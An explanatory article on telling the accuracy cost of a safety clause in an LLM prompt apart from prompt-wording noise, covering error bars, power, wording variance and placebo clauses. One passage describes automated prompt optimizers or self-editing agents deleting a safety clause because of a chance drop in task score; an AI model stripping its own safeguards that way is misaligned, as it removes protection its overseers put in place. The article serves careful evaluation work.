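# Telling the cost of a safety clause from prompt-sensitivity noise

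## What is being measured, and how prompt wording interferes

A large language model works from a prompt, the text it receives ahead of or along with a user's request. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, describe a stack of standing instructions: the model's provider sets baseline rules, the application's developer adds more, and the user can add lasting preferences beneath both. A safety clause is a sentence or short passage in these instructions that tells the model to refuse, check, warn or avoid something for safety's sake. A developer may want to know whether such a clause makes the model worse at its ordinary work.

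Suppose the developer tests the assistant on 250 questions, with and without the clause. The assistant answers 205 correctly (82%) without the clause and 200 (80%) with it. The clause may not have caused this drop of two percentage points, because the scores differ by only five questions. A gap of that size could also have appeared if the developer had added a blank line instead of the clause, or had run the same prompt twice.

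The carrier prompt is everything in the prompt except the safety clause. Each question has a question-level score, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the test score is the average of these. The clause cost is how many percentage points the clause takes off the test score, and it is negative if the clause raises the score. A wording variant is a version of a prompt that makes the same request with different phrasing, format or order.

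Clause cost covers only the ordinary task, so it leaves out the clause's benefits. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They added one sentence asking for secure code to each of 450 programming tasks and reran four current models. The share of tasks with working code changed by −3.2 to +2.5 points. The share with code that was both working and secure rose by 15.6 to 21.5 points on three of the models and by 1.1 on the fourth.

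### Chance, and the effect of inserting any text

Prompt sensitivity can mislead the developer in two quite different ways, and they need different remedies.

One is chance. The 250 questions are a sample of those the developer might have asked, and another 250 would have given different scores. Models also commonly pick their words partly at random, so an identical prompt can produce a different answer on the next run. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, repeated identical requests to a model that chooses from a list of options, and the top choice stayed the same for 96.8 to 100% of them. At the lower end of that range, eight answers in 250 would change with no edit to the prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the two sources of noise separately in comparisons between pairs of models, and found that the randomness of answers usually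 contributed more than the choice of questions. The carrier's wording adds a further accident, since the developer could have written it differently. Such accidents can produce a two-point gap when the clause has no effect, and can just as easily hide a real cost if they favour the run with the clause.

The other problem, which would remain even without random variation, is that inserting a clause changes more than the safety content of a prompt. It also makes the prompt longer, moves its later parts further down, and may change its format. For example, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), a study of coding agents, added a "Safety Requirements" heading and a 15-word sentence reminding the agent to "follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities" when resolving an issue. If accuracy falls after such an insertion, the fall may be real but unrelated to security, since a paragraph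 about office opening hours might have lowered accuracy just as much.

An instruction's length and position affect how well models follow it, even when its content stays the same. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) covers nine models that had to follow instructions about exact counts. A longer form of the same affirmative instruction lowered compliance by 6.7 points, and moving the instruction's target to a later position lowered it by 18.2 points. These figures measure compliance with the reworded instruction, not the effect of a safety clause on the surrounding task, but they give reason to doubt that an added clause can do harm only through its meaning.

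An edit meant to change one feature of a prompt often changes another, and the measured difference then reflects both changes. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) show this in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* with a case from SycEval, a benchmark of sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to drop a correct answer when a user objects. The SycEval team had compared objections made before the model's answer with objections made after it, and attributed the difference to timing. But in the milder versions, only the early objection named a specific rival answer. Gupta and colleagues added a late objection that also named one. Naming an answer raised the rate at which models went along with the user by 14.1 to 49.5 points, and with naming held equal, the timing effect reversed in three of the five model conditions they tested. Reanalysing the original scores could not have revealed this, because the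 original design had no condition in which one feature varied without the other. Similarly, the developer with scores of 82% and 80% cannot use them to separate the effect of what the clause says from the effect of adding a clause at all.

### Error, confidence and power

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies standard statistical tools for handling chance to tests of language models. It treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger unseen population, and estimates how far the score on the sample is likely to be from the score on the whole population.

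The standard error is the typical size of that miss. For right-or-wrong questions, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score and n is the number of questions. A score of 82% on 250 questions has a standard error of 2.4 points, so each of the developer's scores has a standard error as large as the gap between them. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of their difference would be 3.5 points.

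The developer can get a more precise estimate because both prompts were tested on the same questions. Subtracting each question's score without the clause from its score with the clause gives the paired difference, which removes much of the error that comes from some questions being harder than others. If 15 questions went from right to wrong when the clause was added and 10 went from wrong to right, the average paired difference is still −2 points, but its standard error is now 2.0 points.

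A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and intervals built this way contain the true value about 95 times in 100. The interval for the clause cost runs from −1.9 to 5.9 points, so the data are compatible with a clause that lowers performance by nearly six points and with one that raises it by nearly two.

A significance test on the same data instead assumes that the clause has no effect and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. Twenty-five answers changed. If each had been equally likely to change for better or worse, a split of 15 to 10 or more lopsided would occur about 42% of the time. Researchers conventionally require less than 5% to call a result significant, so this one is far from significant. The clause may still have an effect. Bodner's study labels a planned test that failed to pass "not shown"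 and warns that this never means "no effect".

How much a nonsignificant result tells the developer depends on the test's power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose the clause lowers the score by two points. With a standard error of 2.0, the test would reach significance only about 17% of the time. The rest of the time, the developer might wrongly conclude that the clause has no effect. A significant result would overstate the effect, because the measured drop has to be at least 3.9 points to reach significance, about twice the true drop.

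Using four times as many questions halves the standard error, but more data does not remove bias, which is an error that pushes every measurement the same way. Removing bias takes a different comparison. If a kitchen scale reads 30 grams too high, the average of a thousand weighings will be very precise and still 30 grams too high. Similarly, if the developer wants to know how the safety content affects the score and compares only "clause" with "no clause", 25,000 questions will narrow the interval to about 0.4 points either side, but the estimate will still mix the effect of content with those of length and position.

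### Three questions that a study may ask

Which comparison is right depends on what the developer wants to know. "Does the clause cost accuracy?" can mean at least three things.

The cost of a safety clause can mean its cost in one exact prompt. The clause and the rest of the prompt are fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from the choice of questions and the variation between runs. With enough questions and runs, a plain comparison with and without the clause gives an unbiased answer. The clause's length and position don't need to be controlled for, because they are part of what the developer will ship. The result may not hold after the next edit to the rest of the prompt.

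The cost of a safety clause can also mean its average cost over reasonable wordings. In this sense, the carrier and the phrasing of the clause are each one draw from many that would have served as well. A single phrasing can be a poor guide to the rest. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, one instruction built on "avoid" fell 20.5 points below the plain positive form, while a second "avoid" instruction stayed close to it. A study of the average therefore has to try several wordings and score every question under each. Bodner does this for other changes to a prompt, scoring each question by the share of instruction wordings under which the model gets it right. More runs of one wording are no substitute, because they don't measure the effect of other wordings. The average can also hide differences between carriers. For example, a clause that leaves the score unchanged in one carrier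 and lowers it by six points in another has an average cost of three points.

Or it can mean the cost of the safety content beyond that of neutral text. This takes a third version of the prompt, with a harmless passage of matching length, position and format where the clause would go (a placebo clause). Write A for the score with nothing inserted, N for the score with neutral text and C for the score with the safety clause. Then

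A − C = (A − N) + (N − C).

The total drop in score from adding a safety clause (A − C) is the drop from inserting any text of that shape (A − N) plus the drop from the safety content (N − C). If very large tests gave 82% with no clause (A), 80.5% with a neutral clause (N) and 80% with the safety clause (C), the safety clause would lower the score by two points, 1.5 of them from the insertion. A study could correctly report either the two-point drop from the clause or the half-point drop from its safety content. A careful study will therefore state which drop it reports, and whether it measured that drop for one prompt or averaged it over many wordings.

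### Who needs the answer

A developer deciding whether to keep a clause mainly needs to know how much it lowers performance in the exact prompt users will get. Separating the effect of inserting text from the effect of the clause's content becomes useful afterwards. If most of the loss comes from the insertion, a shorter clause or a different position may recover it without weakening the protection. If most of it comes from the content, the developer has to trade performance against protection.

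Even a well-resourced developer can get the plain comparison wrong. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic added a line to the prompt of its coding assistant, Claude Code, to limit the length of the model's messages. This was the same kind of decision as adding a safety clause, although the line concerned brevity. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After users complained about quality, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after shipping it. The post gives no question count or error range for the 3%, so readers cannot judge how much of the drop was due to chance.

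The opposite result came in July, when Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reported that the company had cut over 80% of the same assistant's prompt for its newer models "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". The post doesn't state how small a loss those evaluations could measure, so it is hard to tell how reassuring the result is. It also explains that the prompt had once included strong guidance to avoid worst cases such as deleted files. Such accidents are rare enough that they may barely affect an ordinary coding score.

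Published estimates of the performance loss are harder to interpret because they vary so widely. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) puts the average loss from appended security requirements at 15.9 points for ChatGPT and 6.0 for Gemini. In *RealSec-bench* (2026), security guidelines reduced the share of tasks Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved from 16.19% to 9.52%, which fits a drop from 17 tasks to 10 out of 105. Results on other models were mixed. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety-aware prompt changed the success rate on 56 harmless tasks by between −8.9 and +3.6 points across four models. The 8.9-point fall is five tasks, the same number as in the developer's two-point gap. Wu and colleagues used eight times as many tasks and found both gains and losses, though they tried each task only once. The disagreement extends well beyond security. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers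 on standing instructions and found contradictory claims about whether they help or hurt performance. A reader who wants to apply a figure to another prompt needs the average over wordings. The first four studies only compare a prompt with added safety text to one without it, so they can't separate the effect of what the text says from the effect of inserting any text.

Automated systems may also need to know whether a safety clause lowers the task score or the difference is noise. An automatic prompt optimizer rewrites a prompt, scores each version on a set of questions and keeps the version that scores best. Some agents can edit their own instructions in much the same way. If these systems select versions by task score alone, the harm a safety clause prevents doesn't count, and a two-point gap due to chance is enough to get the clause deleted.

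## How far accuracy moves under trivial prompt changes

Whether a two-point drop deserves attention depends on how much the score moves when someone rewords the prompt without changing what it asks for. A model's wording noise is the spread of its scores across such rewordings. Published figures range from under half a point to dozens of points. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers summarise the spread, how they mark the answers and how drastically they edit the prompts.

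### Early findings

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of few-shot prompts, which show a model some solved examples before the question. They varied details such as the capitals in "Answer", the colon after it, the spacing between fields and the numbering of options. They tested 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, mostly on open models such as LLaMA-2, with ten randomly drawn formats per task. A model got a question right if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than any other permitted answer. A search program called FormatSpread used half its allotted test questions to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. The median accuracy gap between the two was 7.5 points, and with LLaMA-2-13B the gap reached 76.

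A change of format could also reverse a statistically significant result. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points under a second format. In 76% of these reversals, both results were significant on 1,000 questions. Both could be correct for their own formats, because a significance test over questions accounts for the choice of questions but not the choice of format.

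In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues varied the phrasing of instructions rather than the layout, testing 20 models on 39 tasks. For most of the tasks, a language model wrote the paraphrases and human checkers removed the bad ones, leaving 175 to 240 per task on average. They tested each paraphrase on 100 questions and marked the answers by exact string matching or with the benchmark's own script. On a task that asked for a word without a given letter, Falcon-7B succeeded 81% of the time when the instruction used "does not contain" and 19% when it used "does not have". The direction of such effects was also unpredictable. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the score of one Flan-T5 model by 28 points on average and raised that of a larger one by 46.

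The pairs with the largest accuracy differences are a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary edit, because the researchers picked them out of a very large number of comparisons. The models are also long out of date. But both studies showed that testing a model with a single wording can give misleading results, and that the best wording for one model may be a bad one for another.

### Ranges and standard deviations

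Sclar and colleagues report the best score minus the worst. Readers can easily mistake this range for a standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. The range is always larger, and it grows with the number of prompt variants. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected range is about 3.1 standard deviations with ten variants, 4.1 with 30 and 5.8 with 320. A researcher who tries more variants will therefore report a larger range even if the model is no more sensitive.

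The number of formats matters when comparing ranges. Sclar and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 with 320 formats and found a median range of 6.4 points, close to the 7.5 they found with ten. But the factors above convert 7.5 points to a standard deviation of about 2.4, and 6.4 points to only 1.1. The conversion is rough, since real scores may not follow a bell curve and FormatSpread estimates the extremes from part of the data.

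Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give both statistics in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*. They changed only the character that separates the solved examples in a few-shot prompt, trying 30 separators such as a comma, a hash sign and a new line. They used a standard open-source evaluation program and multiple-choice tests, including MMLU (general knowledge) and ARC-Challenge (school science).

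| Model and test | Average score | Standard deviation | Best minus worst | Range in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMLU | 69.3 | 8.8 | 45.6 | 5.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MMLU | 43.4 | 6.0 | 29.4 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 49.7 | 5.7 | 23.5 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU | 73.7 | 4.1 | 16.1 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ARC-Challenge | 68.7 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 48.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 4.1 |

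GPT-4o's range of 45.6 points comes from just two prompts. It scored 79% with "@" between the examples and 33% with a question mark. A developer who would never separate examples with question marks doesn't face that risk. In the table, Llama-3.1-70B's standard deviation with the same 30 characters was nearly seven times as large on MMLU as on ARC-Challenge, which is a reason not to borrow a figure from another test.

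The range is even larger when results are combined across wordings question by question. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models about 20 rewordings of each problem in three maths and knowledge tests, and a language model marked the answers. The share of problems a model got right under at least one wording was on average 74.7 points higher than the share it got right under every wording. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original wording of a set of school maths problems but solved only 38.2% of them under every wording.

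That 38.2% combines errors from different wordings rather than coming from any single one. Suppose a model scores 93%, and each of 20 rewordings independently makes 5% of its correct answers wrong. Any one rewording then lowers the score to about 88%, but only 36% of the correct answers stay correct under all 20, so the "worst case" is 33%. This measure suits someone who needs an answer to stay correct however a user phrases the question. It is almost no help in estimating how far a test score would move if the developer rewrote the prompt once.

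### Brittle scoring rules

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and scored the four open models' multiple-choice answers in two ways. The first, log-likelihood scoring, compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options as the next piece of text and takes the most likely option as its answer. In the second, the model wrote a reply and another language model judged whether it matched the correct answer.

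On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which must be a misprint because 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can span at most about 2.5 points. The judge also made the rankings of the four models more consistent across templates, raising their average correlation from 0.30 to 0.92.

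The two methods differ in more than strictness, which weakens the comparison. Under log-likelihood scoring, the model doesn't write a reply, so the result shows that this scoring method is unstable, but not that every strict rule for reading a written reply would be. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a rule that could recognise equivalent mathematical expressions did about as well as the judge. Judges also add some noise. The standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash on ARC-Challenge was 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them, and the wording of a judge's prompt may matter too.

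A safety clause can appear to reduce accuracy in this way even when the model's answers are still right. Suppose the developer's scorer requires each reply to begin with the letter of an answer, and the clause tells the model to mention any safety risk before answering. The model now opens some replies with "I see no safety risk here" before giving the right letter, and the scorer marks them wrong. Five such replies among 250 questions would lower the score from 205 correct to 200, which accounts for the developer's entire two-point drop. The same problem can occur under log-likelihood scoring, where it is harder to see. The clause makes an opening remark the most likely continuation, so the scorer compares the small probabilities of letters that the model was not about to write.

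Adding a sentence that only describes the prompt's format can also raise a score. When Su and colleagues added a line naming the character that separated the examples, Llama-3.1-70B's average score on a test of common sense rose from 52.2% to 77.8%.

Some format failures are real problems for users, though. If the developer's own software reads only the first character of a reply, users will see the same failure the scorer recorded. Refusing to answer a harmless question is also a real problem. The developer can tell these cases apart by reading the replies that went from right to wrong, counting unreadable replies separately from wrong answers and refusals, and rescoring the replies to both prompts with a more tolerant rule.

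### Results on more recent models

By contrast, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Brittlebench* that frontier models remain brittle. They applied 15 kinds of edit to the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks. The models could reason in writing before placing an answer letter inside a tag, and the scorer read only the tag. Claude Opus 4.5 ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from its answers, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in points, for some of the edits.

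| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 78.6% | 74.0% |
| Typos | −4.3 | −9.3 |
| Runs of extra spaces | −6.5 | −4.5 |
| Added persona | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| Added emotional phrase | −0.6 | −4.1 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| New lines at both ends | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| Rewording with other vocabulary | −0.1 | −4.8 |
| Rewording with other sentence structure | −0.4 | −5.7 |

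The largest losses come from edits that no developer would make on purpose. The default setting for typos gives each word a 50% chance of damage. Rewording hardly affected Claude Opus 4.5 but lowered GPT-5's score by about five points. The GPT-5 figure is uncertain because it varied widely between benchmarks, and the 95% interval for the model's largest loss from rewording runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points. The rows for personas and emotional phrases are the most relevant to safety clauses, since these edits also insert text that the task doesn't need. A safety clause that lowered GPT-5's score by four points in this set-up would do no more damage than a persona.

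*Brittlebench* also contains the claim that trivial edits account for up to half of the "performance variance" of a model. This is easy to misread as a claim about test scores. The variance in question is that of single answers, each of which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. For a model that is right a share p of the time, it equals p(1 − p). The researchers split it into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question across its variants.

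The first part is large when the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The second is large when rewording a question changes whether the model gets it right.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It gets 640 right and 40 wrong under every wording, and gets the other 320 right under half of the wordings. Its accuracy is 80%, so the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Each of the 320 unstable questions has a variance of 0.25, which averages to 0.08 over the whole test. Wording therefore explains half of the variance. But if the unstable questions flip independently, most of the flips cancel, and the standard deviation of the test score across wordings is only 0.9 points.

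The share was around half for most of the open models and somewhat over a quarter for the two commercial ones. Harsher edits would raise it. For the edits tested, it is an upper limit on the effect of wording, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once and could not separate that effect from run-to-run noise, the spread of scores when the same prompt is run again.

Recent models were steadier in other tests. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three very different prompts: a plain question, an expert persona with a method to follow, and an instruction to answer with a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. For both models, every comparison between prompts passed an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference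 is smaller than a margin fixed in advance, here two points. But scores this high leave little room for movement, since a model at 98.8% has only about 12 wrong answers. The two small models, which scored around 60%, failed every equivalence test, although their differences between prompts were not significant.

Chance can look like prompt sensitivity. On a separate test of 77 questions, one of those small models scored 53.2% with the plain prompt and 70.1% with the single-letter prompt, a statistically significant difference. On the 1,037 questions, it scored 63.2% and 62.7% with the same two prompts.

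*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) compared answers under four equivalent prompts written in different clinical styles. In one of the two settings, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.964 and GPT-5 0.947 on an agreement scale where 1 is perfect, while weaker open models changed their answers far more.

### Steady averages, unsteady answers

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because average accuracy can stay stable while many individual answers change. Hua and colleagues found evidence of this themselves when they had people mark the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions were marked either right every time or wrong every time, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, only 52% were. Because people did the marking, errors by a scoring program can't explain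 the changes. Similarly, *FormInv* (2026), a test of mathematical reasoning, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 was 86% accurate overall but inconsistent on half of the theorems when they were stated in equivalent forms.

Some of this inconsistency would appear even without rewording. To measure the effect of rewording separately, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, gave four models seven wordings of each question and collected five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% across repeated answers. When the models always chose the most likely next word, repeated runs still disagreed in 0.2 to 4.9% of cases,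 and different wordings disagreed in up to 16.4%.

The data from Hua and colleagues suggest that, with sensible scoring, a reasonably modern model's average score often moves by only about a point between ordinary prompt templates. The data do not show that its individual answers are stable. *Brittlebench* provides evidence that individual answers are unstable and that damaged text lowers accuracy, but only weak evidence that an ordinary rewrite will move a score far. The main exception is GPT-5, which lost accuracy when prompts were reworded. Scoring could still account for part of those losses, because nobody rescored the replies with a judge.

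Changes in individual answers matter to the developer even when average accuracy holds steady. Adding the one-sentence safety clause changed 25 of 250 answers (10%) from right to wrong or the reverse, which is within the range Faghih and colleagues found for rewording alone. Their figures are only a rough guide, though, because they reworded the question, while a safety clause changes the text around it.

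### Measuring one's own wording noise

A developer cannot look up the wording noise of a particular assistant, because it depends on the model, the test and the scorer together. Newer models have also succeeded most of those in the published studies. But measuring it takes only about 20 runs of the test:

1. Write 10 to 20 variants of the carrier, without the safety clause, that the developer would be equally willing to ship. Vary the phrasing, order and layout, leave out deliberate typos, and settle the list before looking at any scores.
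2. Run every variant once on the same questions, with the same settings and scorer.
3. Run one of the variants several more times without changing it.
4. Calculate the variance of the scores across variants and the variance across the repeated runs. Subtract the second from the first and take the square root.

The subtraction removes the run-to-run noise. It has to use variances (squared standard deviations) because the variances of independent noise sources add, and their standard deviations don't.

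Suppose the developer writes 11 alternatives to the original carrier. Out of 250 questions, the model answers 205 correctly with the original, and 199, 208, 203, 210, 197, 206, 201, 204, 208, 195 and 200 with the alternatives. The average of the 12 scores is 203. The squared distances from it add up to 242, and dividing by 11 (one less than the number of variants) gives a variance of 22. Its square root is 4.7 answers, or 1.9 percentage points.

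The developer then runs the original carrier until it has eight scores: 205, 203, 208, 204, 202, 207, 206 and 205. Their variance is 4, so the run-to-run noise is two answers, or 0.8 points. This noise can be smaller. *PoTRE* (2026), a study of a reasoning method, reports a standard deviation of 0.37 points for identical reruns. The variance due to wording is 22 − 4 = 18, so the wording noise is 4.2 answers, or about 1.7 points. Subtracting the standard deviations instead of the variances would give 1.1 points, which is too low.

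If the developer averages each variant's scores over several runs, the variance to subtract is the run-to-run variance divided by the number of runs per variant. A negative result means the wording noise was too small for this test to detect.

The model answered 200 questions correctly with the safety clause in the prompt. Four of the 11 alternative carriers, none of which contains any safety text, also scored 200 or lower, so a two-point drop from the original is not unusual for an edit to this prompt. A developer who had tried only the best and worst variants, which are six points apart, would have estimated the noise very differently.

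Twelve variants give only a rough estimate of how much scores spread because of wording. If scores follow a bell curve, these results are compatible with a true spread of about one to three points. The upper limit would be nearly three times the estimate with five variants, and about one and a half times with 20.

Part of the 1.7 points would disappear in a longer test. Two equally good variants will still get different scores on 250 questions, because each happens to fail on different ones. To estimate the effect of these scattered flips, the developer can count the questions that the model gets right under one variant and wrong under the other, then average that count over every pair of variants. Half the average is the variance that scattered flips alone would cause. If two variants disagree on 30 questions on average, scattered flips account for 15 of the total variance of 22, including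 the 4 from run-to-run noise. The remaining 7 is equivalent to a standard deviation of 2.6 answers, or 1.1 points, and reflects some wordings being better than others overall. Using 1,000 questions would reduce the spread between variants from 1.9 points to about 1.3, but no number of questions would bring it below 1.1.

The wording noise measures how much scores differ between carriers. It is not the margin of error for the clause cost, because a comparison with and without the clause can use the same carrier. If a carrier scores three points below average both with and without the clause, that weakness cancels out of the difference. However, the clause may do more harm in some carriers than in others, and that variation does not cancel. To measure it, the developer has to insert the clause into every carrier and run them all again.

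## Choosing the prompts to compare

The clause cost is a difference between two scores, so its meaning depends on which prompt the developer compares with the one containing the clause. Suppose the assistant answers customers' questions about household appliances, and its carrier prompt reads: "You answer customers' questions about our household appliances. Use only the manual supplied with each question. Give the answer in your first sentence, then explain it briefly." A full set of prompts for testing one safety clause in this carrier could look like this:

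| Prompt | What the model receives with each question and manual |
|---|---|
| No system prompt | No standing instructions |
| Neither | The carrier alone |
| Clause | The carrier, then: "Before you answer, check whether the repair could injure someone. If it could, warn the customer and recommend a qualified technician." |
| Placebo | The carrier, then: "Before you answer, check whether the message mentions trade fairs. If it does, thank the customer and recommend the exhibition calendar." |
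| Paraphrase | The carrier, then: "First consider whether anyone could get hurt doing this repair. Where that is possible, say so and suggest hiring a professional." |
| Moved clause | The safety clause, then the carrier |
| Identical repeat | The carrier alone, run a second time |

### What each comparison isolates

Comparing the prompt that contains the safety clause with no system prompt is the least informative comparison, because it removes the other instructions along with the clause, including the one to give the answer first. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) made this comparison with a safety-oriented system prompt. All three models became safer with the prompt, and its effect on legitimate requests varied by model. That variation may come from the safety wording or simply from having a system prompt.

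Comparing a prompt with the same prompt minus only the safety clause measures the clause's total effect on performance in that prompt. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 built each application twice, once from a specification that never mentioned security and once from the same text, byte for byte, with a security section added at the end. The researchers did not draft several security sections and pick the best, so they could not favour a wording that happened to score well.

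Even a clean deletion removes everything the clause contains. Wu and colleagues added a sentence to their coding tasks asking for code that "satisfies the functional requirements while also being secure". The reminder to get the code working may have offset some of the performance lost to the security request. The block added in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) named mechanisms such as password hashing and secure session cookies. This encouraged coding agents to build login systems even for applications that had no users, so the comparison measured extra features as well as extra caution.

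An instruction that encourages the opposite behaviour is also a poor baseline, because it can change the score too. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested agents with no added text, with a passage telling them to verify that each tool call was authorised, and with one telling them to call tools proactively. If the safety passage lowered a task score by one point and the proactive passage raised it by three, comparing the two would show a four-point drop. Comparing the safety passage with no added text would show the correct drop of one point.

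A placebo clause shows how much of the performance loss comes from the safety content, to the extent that the placebo text is neutral. Comparing the clause with a paraphrase shows how much the result depends on phrasing, but not how much either version lowers performance, because both add text and safety content. Moving the clause shows whether its position matters, but any added text might lower performance more in one position than in another. To tell whether the position effect is specific to the safety content, the developer needs to test a placebo in both positions.

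### The identical-prompt comparison

To check the whole procedure, the developer can run the same prompt twice and treat the second run as a different prompt, using the same scripts and analysis. Some answers will change, but the gains and losses should roughly cancel. If they don't, something other than the prompt may be changing the scores, such as a model update between runs. About one in 20 of these checks will look significant by chance.

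The repeat also shows how many answers change without any edit. *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026) compared prompts with one and two copies of the same instruction. Both versions got 3,793 of 6,300 answers right, but the number of correct answers differed in 341 of the 2,100 pairings of model and question. Of these, 170 had more correct answers with two copies and 171 had more with one. In *CodeAssay* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 91.4% of programming tasks with both a standard and a security-focused prompt, but not the same tasks. A developer can conclude little about the added text from changes like these until they know how many answers change when an identical prompt is repeated.

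The check is still needed at temperature zero. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, edited conversation histories and ran 60 of the edits three times each at temperature zero. Only 43 had the same kind of effect (better, worse or none) every time. The 60 were the edits with the largest effects on the first run, so ordinary edits may be more stable.

### Building a placebo clause

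A placebo clause should match the safety clause in length, position, format and grammar, and it should have no bearing on safety or the task.

The clause and placebo should match in number of tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text. Both have 21 words in the example, but their token counts may differ, so the developer should check them with the tokenizer of the model under test. Li and colleagues matched the length of neutral text by counting stretches of characters between spaces, and a later check on one model showed that the token counts differed substantially.

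The placebo should be an instruction because the safety clause is one. A notice about office opening hours would control for extra text but not for an extra instruction. The trade-fair placebo is in the imperative and gives the model a condition to check, and the developer can search the 250 questions to make sure the condition never applies. If the safety clause has a heading or capital letters, the placebo should have them too.

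How much of the clause's structure the placebo should copy depends partly on how a study defines the effect of the safety content. Suppose the model loses accuracy because it stops to check a condition before it answers. The trade-fair placebo would cause the same loss, so the safety content would not appear to reduce accuracy. A study that used the opening-hours notice instead would attribute the whole loss to the safety content. Both results are correct for the placebo used, so a study should print the placebo's exact text.

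Published placebos differ widely in what they control for:

- *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) changed only the indentation of the data in the prompt. This controls for reformatting but not for added text.
- *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) gave an agent notes predicting the result of each possible action. One control cut a fixed neutral sentence to the length of each note. Another kept the real notes but attached them to the wrong actions, which preserved their vocabulary and style.
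- *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used a reminder to give a clear, properly formatted choice with a brief explanation. That suited a study of the model's internal activity, but in an accuracy test it could raise the score by making answers easier to read.

### How a placebo can fail

Text meant to be neutral may still improve a model's performance. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) compared skills, which are files of instructions that an agent reads when a task calls for them, with placebos of matching length. In a test of news style, the placebo gave general advice on news writing but none of the rules that the scorer checked. Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 9 of 44 tasks with this placebo and 1 without it, and a second model passed 8 of 68 with it and none without. Chettupalli and Dingari think the advice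 led the models to apply newsroom conventions they had already learned. Comparing a safety clause with a helpful placebo would make the clause seem to reduce performance more than it does. For the appliance assistant, a placebo about checking the model number could have the same effect.

Irrelevant text may also do harm. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) tested an agent in a simulated market, appending at every step a reminder of its investment mandate, a legal notice of the same length, or nothing. The agent followed its mandate slightly less closely with the notice than with nothing appended (p = 0.041, from 15 pairs of runs). But the notice included the sentence "Past performance does not guarantee future results", which is relevant to trading, so the harm may have come from the notice's meaning rather than from the presence of extra text.

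Text that plainly doesn't belong can interfere too. Meng and Chen (2026), in *PsyAgent*, gave a model a personality profile to act out and scored how closely it matched the target. Swapping part of the profile for a same-length passage from a mismatched profile lowered the score from 72.2 to 55.7, a bigger drop than deleting any single component caused. Meng and Chen warn that the mismatched text may itself have interfered, so the drop does not measure the value of the text it replaced.

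A placebo can also be too similar to the real text. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined why small models repeat a tool call that has just failed. Its placebo reported a different failed call that shared most of its wording with the call under study. The placebo therefore reproduced some of the effect it was supposed to exclude, and the comparison understated how much of the effect was specific to the real report. A placebo telling the appliance assistant to "take care with every repair" would have the same fault.

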